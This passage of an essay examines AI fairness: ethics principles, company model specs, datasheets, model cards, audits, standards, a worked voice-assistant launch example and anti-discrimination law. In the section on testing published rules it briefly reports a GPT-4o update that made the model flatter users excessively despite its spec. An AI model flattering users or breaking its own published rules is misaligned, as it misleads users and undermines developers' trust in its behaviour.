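One response is to extend the law, which makes sense for allocative harm. But legislators would need the same ethical arguments to decide what is fair. Few people would also want a court to decide how many of the animals in a chatbot's stories should be female.

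### From the premises to the conclusion

The conclusion also depends on a fifth premise, that people with power over others owe them reasons. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin defended a version of this in the 1990s for health insurers, which must refuse to cover some treatments even though reasonable people disagree about which ones. They proposed four conditions for a legitimate decision. The insurer must publish its reasons, fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant, patients must be able to appeal, and someone must enforce the first three conditions. Pak-Hang Wong applied this approach to algorithmic fairness in a 2020 paper.

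Some people at AI companies accept at least a duty to publish information about how their models behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public clarity about this matters for fairness as well as safety. Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour at OpenAI, told Fox News that people should be allowed to know what goes into a model's responses.

The argument supports a way of making decisions without favouring any particular standard of fairness. A company could meet the first condition by publishing its reasons, whether it chose to have image results mirror the workforce or show equal numbers of men and women.

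### Four proposals

In 2018 Luciano Floridi and 12 colleagues published AI4People, a framework for AI based on four principles long used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and acting justly. Floridi's group compared six existing sets of AI principles, containing 47 in total, and found that most fitted under these four. They added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

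Justice in this framework includes using AI to correct past wrongs such as unfair discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI and preventing new harms. Correcting past wrongs requires more of a company than accurate results. It could justify showing more women in pictures of a parliament than actually sit there. Someone who wants search results to mirror the world would reject this.

The OECD's AI Principles, which member countries adopted in 2019, paired fairness with "human-centred values". In 2024 the OECD revised the principle to list fairness and privacy under respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. It also named harmful bias among the risks that organisations should manage throughout a system's life. The OECD does not define fairness, and the principles are not binding.

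UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, is more specific about who should benefit. It asks companies and governments to consider the needs of different age and language groups, disabled people, and women and girls, and to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing discrimination. It also says that people who suffer discrimination should have an effective remedy. Including language groups matters for speech recognition because error rates vary widely with a speaker's first language. However, a company could argue that improving recognition for a small language group would take more than a reasonable effort.

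Design justice is concerned first with who takes part in a decision. The Design Justice Network, whose ideas Sasha Costanza-Chock developed in a 2020 book, asks designers to centre the process on the people affected and to judge a design by its effect on them rather than by the designer's intentions. It also asks designers to look for what already works in a community before building anything new. Howard University's ownership of its recordings of African American English (AAE) is a partial example of this approach.

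Members of a community may disagree with one another, as the African American English speakers who judged stereotypes for Deas and colleagues did. Involving a community can still reveal harms that outsiders would miss, but the company or the community needs a way to settle disagreements.

### Agreement on the word "fairness"

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 guideline documents from governments, companies and other organisations, leaving out laws and academic papers. No principle appeared in all of the documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice or fairness in 68.

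Fairness had different meanings across the documents. Many focused on preventing unwanted bias and discrimination. Others emphasised diversity and inclusion, fair access to AI and its benefits, or the right to appeal against a decision. Their recommendations for achieving fairness ranged from technical standards and audits to stronger legal rights and a more diverse workforce.

These meanings can lead companies that cite the same principle to different decisions about the same product. Suppose a voice assistant works badly for people with dysarthria. A company that understands fairness as access might release it at once, because some of them would benefit, and improve it later. One that understands fairness as equal treatment might delay the release.

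The Council of Europe (2020) published a later review of 116 documents, which also found sharp disagreement about what to do in practice and no principle common to all the documents. The documents came mainly from Europe, North America and Asia, so even the agreement on general terms may not extend to other regions. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* divides 11 principles, including justice and fairness, into subcategories to try to make them less vague.

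Vague agreement is somewhat useful because once a company has promised fairness, a critic can argue about whether its product is fair without first having to prove that fairness matters. But an engineer cannot tell from the promise what to build.

### What companies promise in 2026

Microsoft first drafted its principles in 2016 and adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Fairness is one of the six, and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* states that "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Someone would have to define fair treatment before a test could show that a product broke this principle.

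Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard is more useful because it divides fairness into goals that correspond closely to quality-of-service, allocative and representational harm. An engineer can test whether a product works about equally well for different groups, although someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

Chatbot developers also publish documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Its first draft included a default to encourage fairness and kindness (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*), and the February 2025 version had a rule called "Uphold fairness" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

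In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* does not list fairness among them. The closest value is care, which includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But norms can be unfair. For example, many workplaces treat mainstream English as more professional than African American English, so a chatbot that follows their norms may reproduce that prejudice.

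The change of headings may matter less than it seems. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considered them similar in philosophy and practice, though he regretted the loss of passages on kindness and loving humanity.

Rules that never mention fairness can also affect it. Under the October version's guidance, as Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should adapt to information about a user without overriding the details of a request. A shopping agent that followed this would not recommend expensive flights to a wealthy user who had asked for the cheapest one. But the guidance also calls for using such information silently or naturally where possible, which could make it harder for users to notice when an agent treats them differently.

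Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. The version published in January 2026 lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals, and the protection of vulnerable groups, among the values Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not have it discriminate illegally against their users. Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, so by default Claude should give balanced information on political questions and withhold its opinions on contested issues.

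The ban on illegal discrimination is fixed, but Claude is meant to weigh fair treatment in general against other values. This weighing lets the model adapt to cases nobody foresaw. It also makes breaches harder to prove, because Anthropic can always reply that another value mattered more.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the code's red lines, which include cyberattacks, mass harm, deception and resistance to shutdown. None of the red lines concerns fair treatment. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the draft does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so a Microsoft product can run on a model outside the code. When the draft came out, Microsoft was not using it to train its models. It planned to revise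 the code after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

### Nobody enforces them

Brent Mittelstadt, who later co-wrote the critique of levelling down, argued in 2019 that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and draw norms from a long professional history. They also use tested methods to turn principles into practice, and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. A software engineer's employer may have aims that conflict with users' interests, and no professional body can bar the engineer from practising.

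Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on ethics in technology companies for a 2023 study and found that they struggled to get attention in companies that reward product launches. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and those who raised problems took personal risks.

Twitter's history shows that such people can change a product, and that their work can easily be ended. In 2020, users complained that the tool for cropping picture previews preferred white faces. The company's researchers tested it and reported in 2021 that it departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. They concluded that users should decide how to crop their own pictures, and Twitter began showing most pictures in full. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed most of the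 team responsible for ethics in machine learning.

Principles are needed even though they lack enforcement, because an enforcer needs a standard to enforce, but they shouldn't be relied on alone. Medicine's principles also came before some of the institutions that now enforce them.

### Ethics as publicity

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they publish principles to improve their image or avoid regulation. Ben Wagner argued in 2018 that companies were offering ethics as an alternative to binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar complaint in 2019 about the European Union's official guidelines, which he had helped write as a member of an expert group. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines" that AI should never cross, and other members insisted on removing the phrase.

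Companies can also rewrite their own promises. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It dropped that list in February 2025. The commitment to avoid unfair bias remained, but it went from being a separate objective to being part of a sentence about testing and safeguards.

Whether a principle is mere publicity depends partly on whether anyone could catch the company breaking it. Hennis advises businesses to treat Microsoft's draft code as evidence of what the company intends, not as a control, and finds it most useful where it describes behaviour specifically enough to test.

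Researchers have started to run such tests. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this. These gaps show that publishing a rule does not guarantee that models will follow it. Publishing is still worthwhile, because without a written rule OpenAI could have described the flattery as a matter of taste.

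### Developers who read the code and carried on

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a professional code of ethics changes developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Only some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. The researchers found no evidence that seeing the code affected participants' decisions.

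The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had 84 people. On a yes-or-no question where answers normally split evenly, the study would reliably detect only a change of about 20 percentage points or more. It also tested only the effect of reading a general code once. A company that requires a system to pass a fairness test before release does not depend on its engineers remembering a principle.

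Documents that describe how a chatbot should behave can affect a product more directly, because developers can train a model on them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, then turned the rules with broad support into a constitution. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including race, age and disability, of a standard test.

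This is better evidence than most that principles can change a product, because the researchers trained both models the same way. But the test used multiple-choice questions, which poorly predict how a chatbot treats real users. The result also does not show which of the public's rules caused the difference.

Evidence from products on sale is harder to interpret. In 2022 Microsoft retired features of its face service that inferred people's emotions and attributes such as gender. Microsoft's *Understand Responsible AI* presents this as an application of the company's principles and explains that misuse of the features could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. However, the company kept the features for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

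Microsoft had adopted its principles four years earlier, however, and had faced criticism of its face analysis throughout that time. It also responded to outside criticism of its speech recognition. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in 2022 that the 2020 study of Black and white speakers had shown its testing before release to be inadequate, and that it had since consulted a sociolinguist and collected more varied speech. The principle of fairness did not lead Microsoft to find the problem, but it may have made it easier for staff to argue for a repair once outsiders had found it.

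### Should the product exist?

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum objected in 2018 that the effort to remove bias from AI is a diversion. People who ask only whether a face-recognition system works equally well for everyone have already accepted that someone should build it. Making the system more accurate for Black people could expose them to more effective surveillance, and correcting the imbalance in its data gives companies a reason to collect more pictures of people.

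Powles and Nissenbaum are right about some products, and about any framework that reduces fairness to equal error rates. A system that predicts criminality from faces would still be unacceptable if it were equally inaccurate for everyone. Their objection is weaker for voice assistants. Someone who cannot use a keyboard is harmed more by an assistant that fails to understand their speech than by the existence of assistants, and would gain little from a debate about whether to abolish assistants.

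Frameworks can also include the question of whether a system should be built or used at all. UNESCO's Recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, however accurate the system is, and design justice allows a community to conclude that it needs no new product. Twitter's researchers found fairly small disparities in the company's image-cropping tool and could have recommended adjusting it, but they asked whether a machine needed to decide how to crop images. Companies have less incentive to ask this about a product that earns them money.

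### Whose politics?

Some critics regard fairness principles as a way for companies to impose their politics on the public. One of the main divisions in American politics is over whether fairness means treating individuals alike or correcting the results of past injustice. When Gemini drew the American founding fathers as Black or Asian, it applied one side's preference for visible diversity where almost nobody wanted it. A few companies that nobody elected set the defaults for more than a billion people.

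The usual reply, that no product can be free of values, is true but doesn't answer the complaint about power. If Google had not adjusted Gemini, it would have reproduced the stereotypes in its training images, and some people would have objected to those too. But a company isn't entitled to choose whichever values it likes just because every default favours some values.

Companies have responded partly by promising restraint. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* committed its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. This commitment helps with questions like how to vote, where a chatbot can explain several views, but an image generator asked for a picture of one doctor cannot show several views of what a doctor looks like.

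Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality. One method comes from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tried this in experiments with about 2,500 people. Participants played a wood-gathering game in which some had better positions than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. Those who did not know their position more often chose an assistant that would help the worst-off player.

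The result suggests that people agree more when they cannot favour themselves. But in a game about wood, it is obvious which player is worst off, while people who disagree about affirmative action often disagree about who is worse off and why. The experiment with a public constitution kept only rules with broad support, which makes the rules more legitimate but leaves the most divisive questions unanswered.

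Another option is to let users choose. This works well when the result affects only the person choosing, as with a voice or the style of a story, but badly when it affects others. An employer who could set a hiring tool's standard of fairness would be choosing for the applicants, and a user who turned off variety in an image generator would still publish the pictures for others to see.

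## Documentation, impact assessments and standards

Researchers and standards bodies have designed documents that let people check whether a company keeps its promise of fairness. Employees record details such as who is in the training data and how often the product fails for each group, and someone else compares these records with the promise.

### Before building

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the people who create a dataset write a datasheet explaining why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The template has more than fifty questions. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the questions for data about people include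 whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by gender or race, and whether the creators got the data from the people themselves or from a third party. Data statements, a similar format for language data, also record the language variety and the speakers' demographics.

A datasheet can affect the decision to use a dataset only if somebody has to read it first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registry. Datasheets take a lot of work to write, so *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full ones for only three popular datasets and introduces a shorter "data brief" for the rest.

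An impact assessment starts from the people a product could affect. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors write one before testing begins. They list the product's possible social, economic and cultural effects and judge how severe each would be where people will use it. One of the paper's invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Even this seemingly low-stakes product would exclude some autistic people and people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs. A company that realised this early could add a button for taking the picture. For a riskier product, such as software that screens families for child abuse, the assessment could lead the company to turn down the project.

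Engineers may not notice their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review. Their role can range from commenting on a finished design to having a veto, and a company should tell them in advance how much say they will have.

### Anticipating harms with ECHO

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) describes a method for collecting people's views on the likely harms of bias before a system exists. Researchers use a language model to list who might be affected, then choose from the list. They also use the model to draft short scenarios, which they refine. In each scenario, one of these people deals with a system that has one kind of bias, such as training data that leave out some groups. Participants choose up to two likely harms from a list. The researchers then make a table with a row for each kind of person and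 a column for each bias. They enter the harms chosen by at least half of the participants, or the most frequently chosen ones if none reaches half.

The researchers tried this on medical diagnosis and hiring, with 251 students and ChatGPT-4 answering the questions. Answers about the same bias differed depending on whom the scenario was about. In the scenario where a company had tested its hiring system on unbalanced data, 72% of the answers about job applicants mentioned lost opportunities, while the most common answer about the system's developers was extra work (47%). A table like this could help a company decide which data to collect or which harms to test for.

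The trial provides little evidence of what affected people think, because the participants were mostly computer science students aged 18 to 25. Each scenario got only about 16 answers. If half of all people would choose a particular harm, its share among 16 answers could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The researchers tested about 205 combinations of a bias and a harm and found 23 links that passed a lenient statistical test, but chance alone would produce roughly 10. They describe the analysis as exploratory and the results as perceptions. A company that makes voice assistants could still use the method if it recruited people who speak the dialects it is worried about.

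### The internal audit

Raji and colleagues also describe a full audit, which a dedicated team of employees carries out before launch. Unlike outsiders, this team can examine the training data and unfinished versions of the model. It first compares the product's purpose with the company's stated principles. It then interviews the engineers, records who is responsible for what, and collects the datasheets and other documents, making the product team write any that are missing. Finally, it tests the product and recommends changes, though the audit can also end in a decision to abandon the product.

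The auditors use failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering, to decide what to test. In a common version, they score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. For example, a voice assistant might sometimes fail to phone for help (severity 9, frequency 2, detection 3) and often play the wrong song (severity 2, frequency 9, detection 3). Both failures score 54, so auditors need to consider severity separately to avoid giving them the same priority.

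Raji and colleagues warn that checklists can become a box-ticking exercise, and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of asking whether they did. Their framework doesn't specify which products should be audited, and they illustrated it with invented clients.

A further weakness is that the auditors work for the company they audit, and employees who can lose their jobs for displeasing management are poorly placed to stop a launch. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the framework, had both left Google by February 2021. Gebru says Google fired her in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, while Google maintains that she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell, alleging that she had broken its security rules.

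### Model cards and complaints

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers write a short document to accompany a finished model, for anyone thinking of using it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists the document's nine sections, one of which gives test results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. A business might choose a different model after reading these results. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, also advises its customers to test combinations of groups and to identify which measures of fairness conflict for their system.

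The format suits a single-purpose model better than a chatbot. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests. Chatbot companies now publish much longer system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking reported scores to records of the test runs and information about the benchmarks, which would make the scores easier to check.

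After releasing a product, a company can monitor how it performs and collect complaints. Makers of medical devices already do this and update their risk assessments as they find new problems. For AI products, support staff would record the complaints and engineers would decide whether to repair or withdraw a feature.

Complaints alone are a poor guide to bias. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of requests from one group and 20% from another, but people in the first group report 2% of failures and people in the second report only 1%. Both groups then complain about 0.2% of their requests, so the complaint rates don't show the disparity. A company also has to keep testing with volunteers from each group.

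### What the standards ask

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, published in January 2023, is the most widely known American guide to this work. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and the company collects feedback from people outside the team that built the system. Under "map", the company works out whom the system could affect, then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.

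Under the line on bias in "measure", which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.11* reproduces, companies should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The line sets no limit on bias, so a company could comply by documenting that its assistant fails half of all dialect speakers. Another part of the framework, in NIST's *Measure*, has companies document the risks they can't or won't measure, which at least makes it harder to ignore a group by leaving it out of testing.

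The framework takes its three categories of bias (computational, human and systemic) from NIST's 2022 publication on the subject. NIST argued there that efforts to fix bias had concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked human and systemic bias. For a voice assistant, a human bias might be a manager's belief that dialect speakers will adapt, and a systemic one might be that the company has never employed dialect speakers. Adding recordings of their speech would not change either. NIST also warned that a system can make balanced predictions and still be unfair, for example because disabled people cannot use it.

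In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Version 1.0 makes workforce diversity a priority in managing risk, so that passage was an obvious candidate for removal. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, predicted that the four functions and most of their detail would survive. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions.

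IEEE 7003-2024, from the engineers' association IEEE, deals with bias more directly. A company that follows it keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias throughout the system's life. The company also identifies the people who influence the system and those it affects, checks whether the data represent them, and watches for changes after release that could make earlier tests outdated.

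ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how organisations manage AI in general. It requires them to assess how each system could affect individuals, groups and society. Outside certifiers can check a company against the standard, and AWS and Anthropic both hold certificates. A certificate confirms that a company's process meets the standard, not that its products treat people fairly. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, describes technical ways to reduce unwanted bias, but only in systems that predict a category or a number. It therefore suits a system that predicts ad clicks better than it suits a chatbot.

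None of these standards tells a company how large a gap between groups is too large.

### A launch in north-east Scotland

Suppose a company plans to launch a voice assistant in north-east Scotland, where many people speak Doric, a dialect in which "fit" means "what" and "far" means "where". The company and its results are invented, but the numbers in the datasheet entry are real figures for Common Voice's English collection.

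| Document and author | Entry | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, by the data team | 267 speakers with Scottish accents, 68,091 clips, all read aloud. Number of Doric speakers unknown | Whether to record more speech before training |
| Impact assessment, by the auditors | Older people living alone may rely on the assistant to phone for help. Severity: high | Whether to offer emergency calls |
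| Notes from meetings with 30 residents | People ask "far's the nearest chemist?" Most do not want the assistant to imitate Doric | Which words to add, and how the assistant talks |
| Audit report, by the auditors | Errors for each group. Older Doric speakers are above the limit | Whether to launch |
| Model card, by the speech engineers | The same results, with a warning about older Doric speakers | Whether a care home buys the product |
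| Monitoring plan, by the support team | Monthly tests with local volunteers, and a phone line for complaints | Whether to withdraw an update |

Before testing, the company decides that the word error rate (WER) must not exceed 10% for any group. These are the results:

| Speakers | Share of words in the test | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Standard English | 80% | 6% |
| Doric, under 60 | 12% | 9% |
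| Doric, 60 and over | 8% | 17% |

The assistant would pass if the company looked only at the average of 7.2%. With a limit for each group, it fails because the figure for the older Doric speakers is too high.

The younger Doric speakers are a harder case, because 9% is only an estimate. If $\bar{w}_g$ is a group's average WER, $s_g$ the standard deviation between its speakers and $n_g$ the number of speakers tested, a cautious company could require

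$$\bar{w}_g + 1.96\,\frac{s_g}{\sqrt{n_g}} \le 10\%.$$

With 40 speakers and a standard deviation of 6 points, the left side is 10.9%, so this group fails too. The company would need to test 139 speakers to pass with the same average. Because a small test set makes passing harder, the company has a reason to recruit more people. If the rule used only the average, a company could test a handful of people and hope for a lucky result.

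The company also needs a limit on failed requests, because a one-word transcription error can lead to the wrong answer. If someone who uses "far" to mean "where" asks "far's the nearest chemist?" and the assistant transcribes it as "how far's the nearest chemist?", it gives a distance instead of directions.

Someone must then have the authority to block the launch. Here the head of internal audit has that authority and can be overruled only by the chief executive, who must give written reasons. The product manager, whose bonus depends on the launch date, has no part in the decision.

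Blocking the launch may not be right, because most people in the region, perhaps including most Doric speakers, would have to wait for a product that already works for them. The auditor could instead grant a six-month approval for a release without emergency calls and with a clear warning to older Doric speakers. Without an expiry date, the company would have little reason to finish the repair once the product was on sale.

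### What companies do in practice

Model cards and datasheets have become popular, at least in principle. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that each proposal has over 2,000 citations, and that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has adopted model cards.

Many model cards contain little information. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. Only 44% of the models on the site had a card, although those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Around 74% of the cards described how the model was trained, but only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Since so few cards reported test results in the expected section, very few can have broken them down by group.

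A card can also mention a disparity without measuring it. In its card for Whisper, OpenAI acknowledges that the recogniser performs unevenly across accents and dialects, and that error rates may be higher for some genders, races or ages. The card does not give an error rate for any dialect, so the company in Scotland could not use it to estimate how large the problem would be. System cards for chatbots are far longer, but OpenAI and Anthropic have often reported bias in them as a score on a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, which does not measure how well the chatbot understands dialect speakers.

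Openness in general has not improved steadily either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the criteria in between, so the fall doesn't prove that companies disclosed less.

Practitioners give several reasons why the work is hard. Michael Madaio and colleagues talked to 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies for a 2022 study. Participants had trouble deciding which groups to test and finding data for those tests, and business priorities favoured paying customers over marginalised groups. Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 people at one large company about documenting data. Those interviewed often didn't see how the documentation questions related to responsible AI, and they wanted the forms built into the tools they already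 used. Both samples are small and come from large companies. Start-ups presumably have the same problems and fewer people to deal with them.

### Does paperwork replace change?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that American employers responded to civil rights law by creating policies and complaint offices, and that courts came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment even where they did little. AI documentation could similarly make a company look careful when it has completed every form described here but launched the product regardless of what they revealed.

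The documents can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In their worked example, Raji and colleagues report that 85.8% of the people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. These figures are almost certainly reversed. An auditor who relied on them would look for bias in the wrong group.

There is some evidence that documentation changes what engineers notice. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a problematic dataset and found that a datasheet helped them recognise its ethical problems. The study did not test whether they would delay a product because of such problems, which is harder than noticing them.

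Edelman's argument applies most strongly to documents that nobody can use to block a dataset or a product. A datasheet that determines whether a dataset enters the registry, or an error limit that the company set before it saw the results, is harder to dismiss as merely symbolic. Companies could help show whether their reviews have any effect by publishing how many launches those reviews have delayed, changed or stopped. If the number is zero, the reviewers are more likely to lack the power to reject a product than to have seen only excellent ones.

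## What the law requires

Unlike voluntary standards, bans on discrimination are legally binding. Legislators wrote most of these bans with employers, landlords and shopkeepers in mind, so the bans fit some AI products much better than others.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In a 1990 British case, a council let pensioners into its swimming pool free. Women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The country's highest court held that this was sex discrimination, whatever the council's motive, because pension age was only a proxy for sex. A model that relies on an equally close proxy could break the same rule. The American equivalent, disparate treatment, usually requires proof of intent.

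Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American terms, occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma or a test score for its better jobs. This excluded more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirement was related to job performance. In an American employment case today, the worker first shows that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, but the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well.

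American agencies have a rule of thumb from 1978 for spotting such disparities in hiring. They compare selection rates and look more closely if

$$\frac{\text{selection rate of the less successful group}}{\text{selection rate of the more successful group}} < 0.8.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring tool that passes 50% of men and 35% of women shows evidence of disparate impact, because the ratio of the two rates, 0.7, is below 0.8. The rule would be a poor guide to other products. The five speech recognisers in the 2020 study got an average of 65% of words right for Black speakers and 81% for white speakers. If each correct word counts as a success, the ratio is just over 0.8 and the systems would pass, although they made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers.

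### Why a bad voice assistant is usually legal

American laws that recognise disparate impact mainly cover jobs, housing and credit. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, but a voice assistant is not such a place. A law from 1866 gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race, but a customer who sues under it must prove intent, and a company that trained its recogniser on too little speech from Black people did not intend to exclude them.

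European Union (EU) law reaches further because it bans indirect racial discrimination in goods and services available to the public. Someone could argue that a company gives an ethnic group a worse service if its assistant misrecognizes that group's speech. They would have to connect the accent to ethnic origin, and the company could reply that it had a legitimate aim and no workable alternative. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required phones and computers with voice control to offer disabled people another way to give commands, but it does not require the voice control to recognize everyone's speech.

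A stereotyped image result is even harder to challenge. A man and a woman who search for pictures of a parliament see the same page, so neither gets worse service, even if the page does representational harm. The EU's directive on sex discrimination in goods and services also excludes the content of media and advertising. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech is another obstacle. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a civil rights suit by writers who accused Baidu of leaving their pro-democracy work out of its search results, ruling that Baidu's choice of results was protected speech.

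The law is much stronger where a product affects access to a job, a home or a loan, as in the settlement with Meta over housing advertisements. In 2023, a California appeals court also let a woman sue Facebook over claims that its tools had kept life insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone has suffered discrimination. How strict they are depends on what a system is for:

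- The act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and using people's faces or voices to infer their race or political opinions.
- High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements. They include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and pricing health insurance, as well as safety components in some regulated products.
- Some other systems have transparency duties. A chatbot, for example, must make clear that it is not a person.
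- Everything else has almost no duties under the act.

Article 10 contains the main rules on bias. Makers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is for. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to prevent and correct them. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes this duty as new. Like the voluntary standards, Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups.

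Most voice assistants, chatbots and search engines are not high-risk, because the list is based on what a system decides, not how many people use it. The list's recruitment category includes placing targeted job advertisements, so it could cover systems that deliver them. The list does not include advertisements for private housing, which receive the strictest treatment in the United States. A company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants takes on the duties of the maker of a high-risk system.

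The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those used in chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation that covers, where applicable, how they looked for bias in the training data. They must show this to the EU's AI Office on request, but users have no right to see it.

### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that complying would have cost more than expected. Digital-rights groups had attacked the wider package of changes as a rollback of fundamental rights.

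The delay could have a lasting effect, because a system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could keep running an old recruitment tool without ever checking its data under Article 10, although discrimination law would still apply. Systems for public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply.

Under the regulation, AI used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component, so most assistants built into other products are not classed as high-risk unless their failure would endanger someone.

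### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company that wants to know whether its assistant works worse for an ethnic minority needs to know who belongs to that minority. EU data protection law makes this difficult. It generally forbids companies to process data on matters such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. (Sex and age are not on this list.)

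The original AI Act made an exception that let makers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data when they needed it to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to the makers and business users of other AI systems and models. The exception therefore now covers voice assistants and chatbots, and it already applies, before the duties for high-risk systems do. But the article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in these other products.

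A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the sensitive data, for example by replacing names with codes, and record why it needed them. It may not give any other party access to them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

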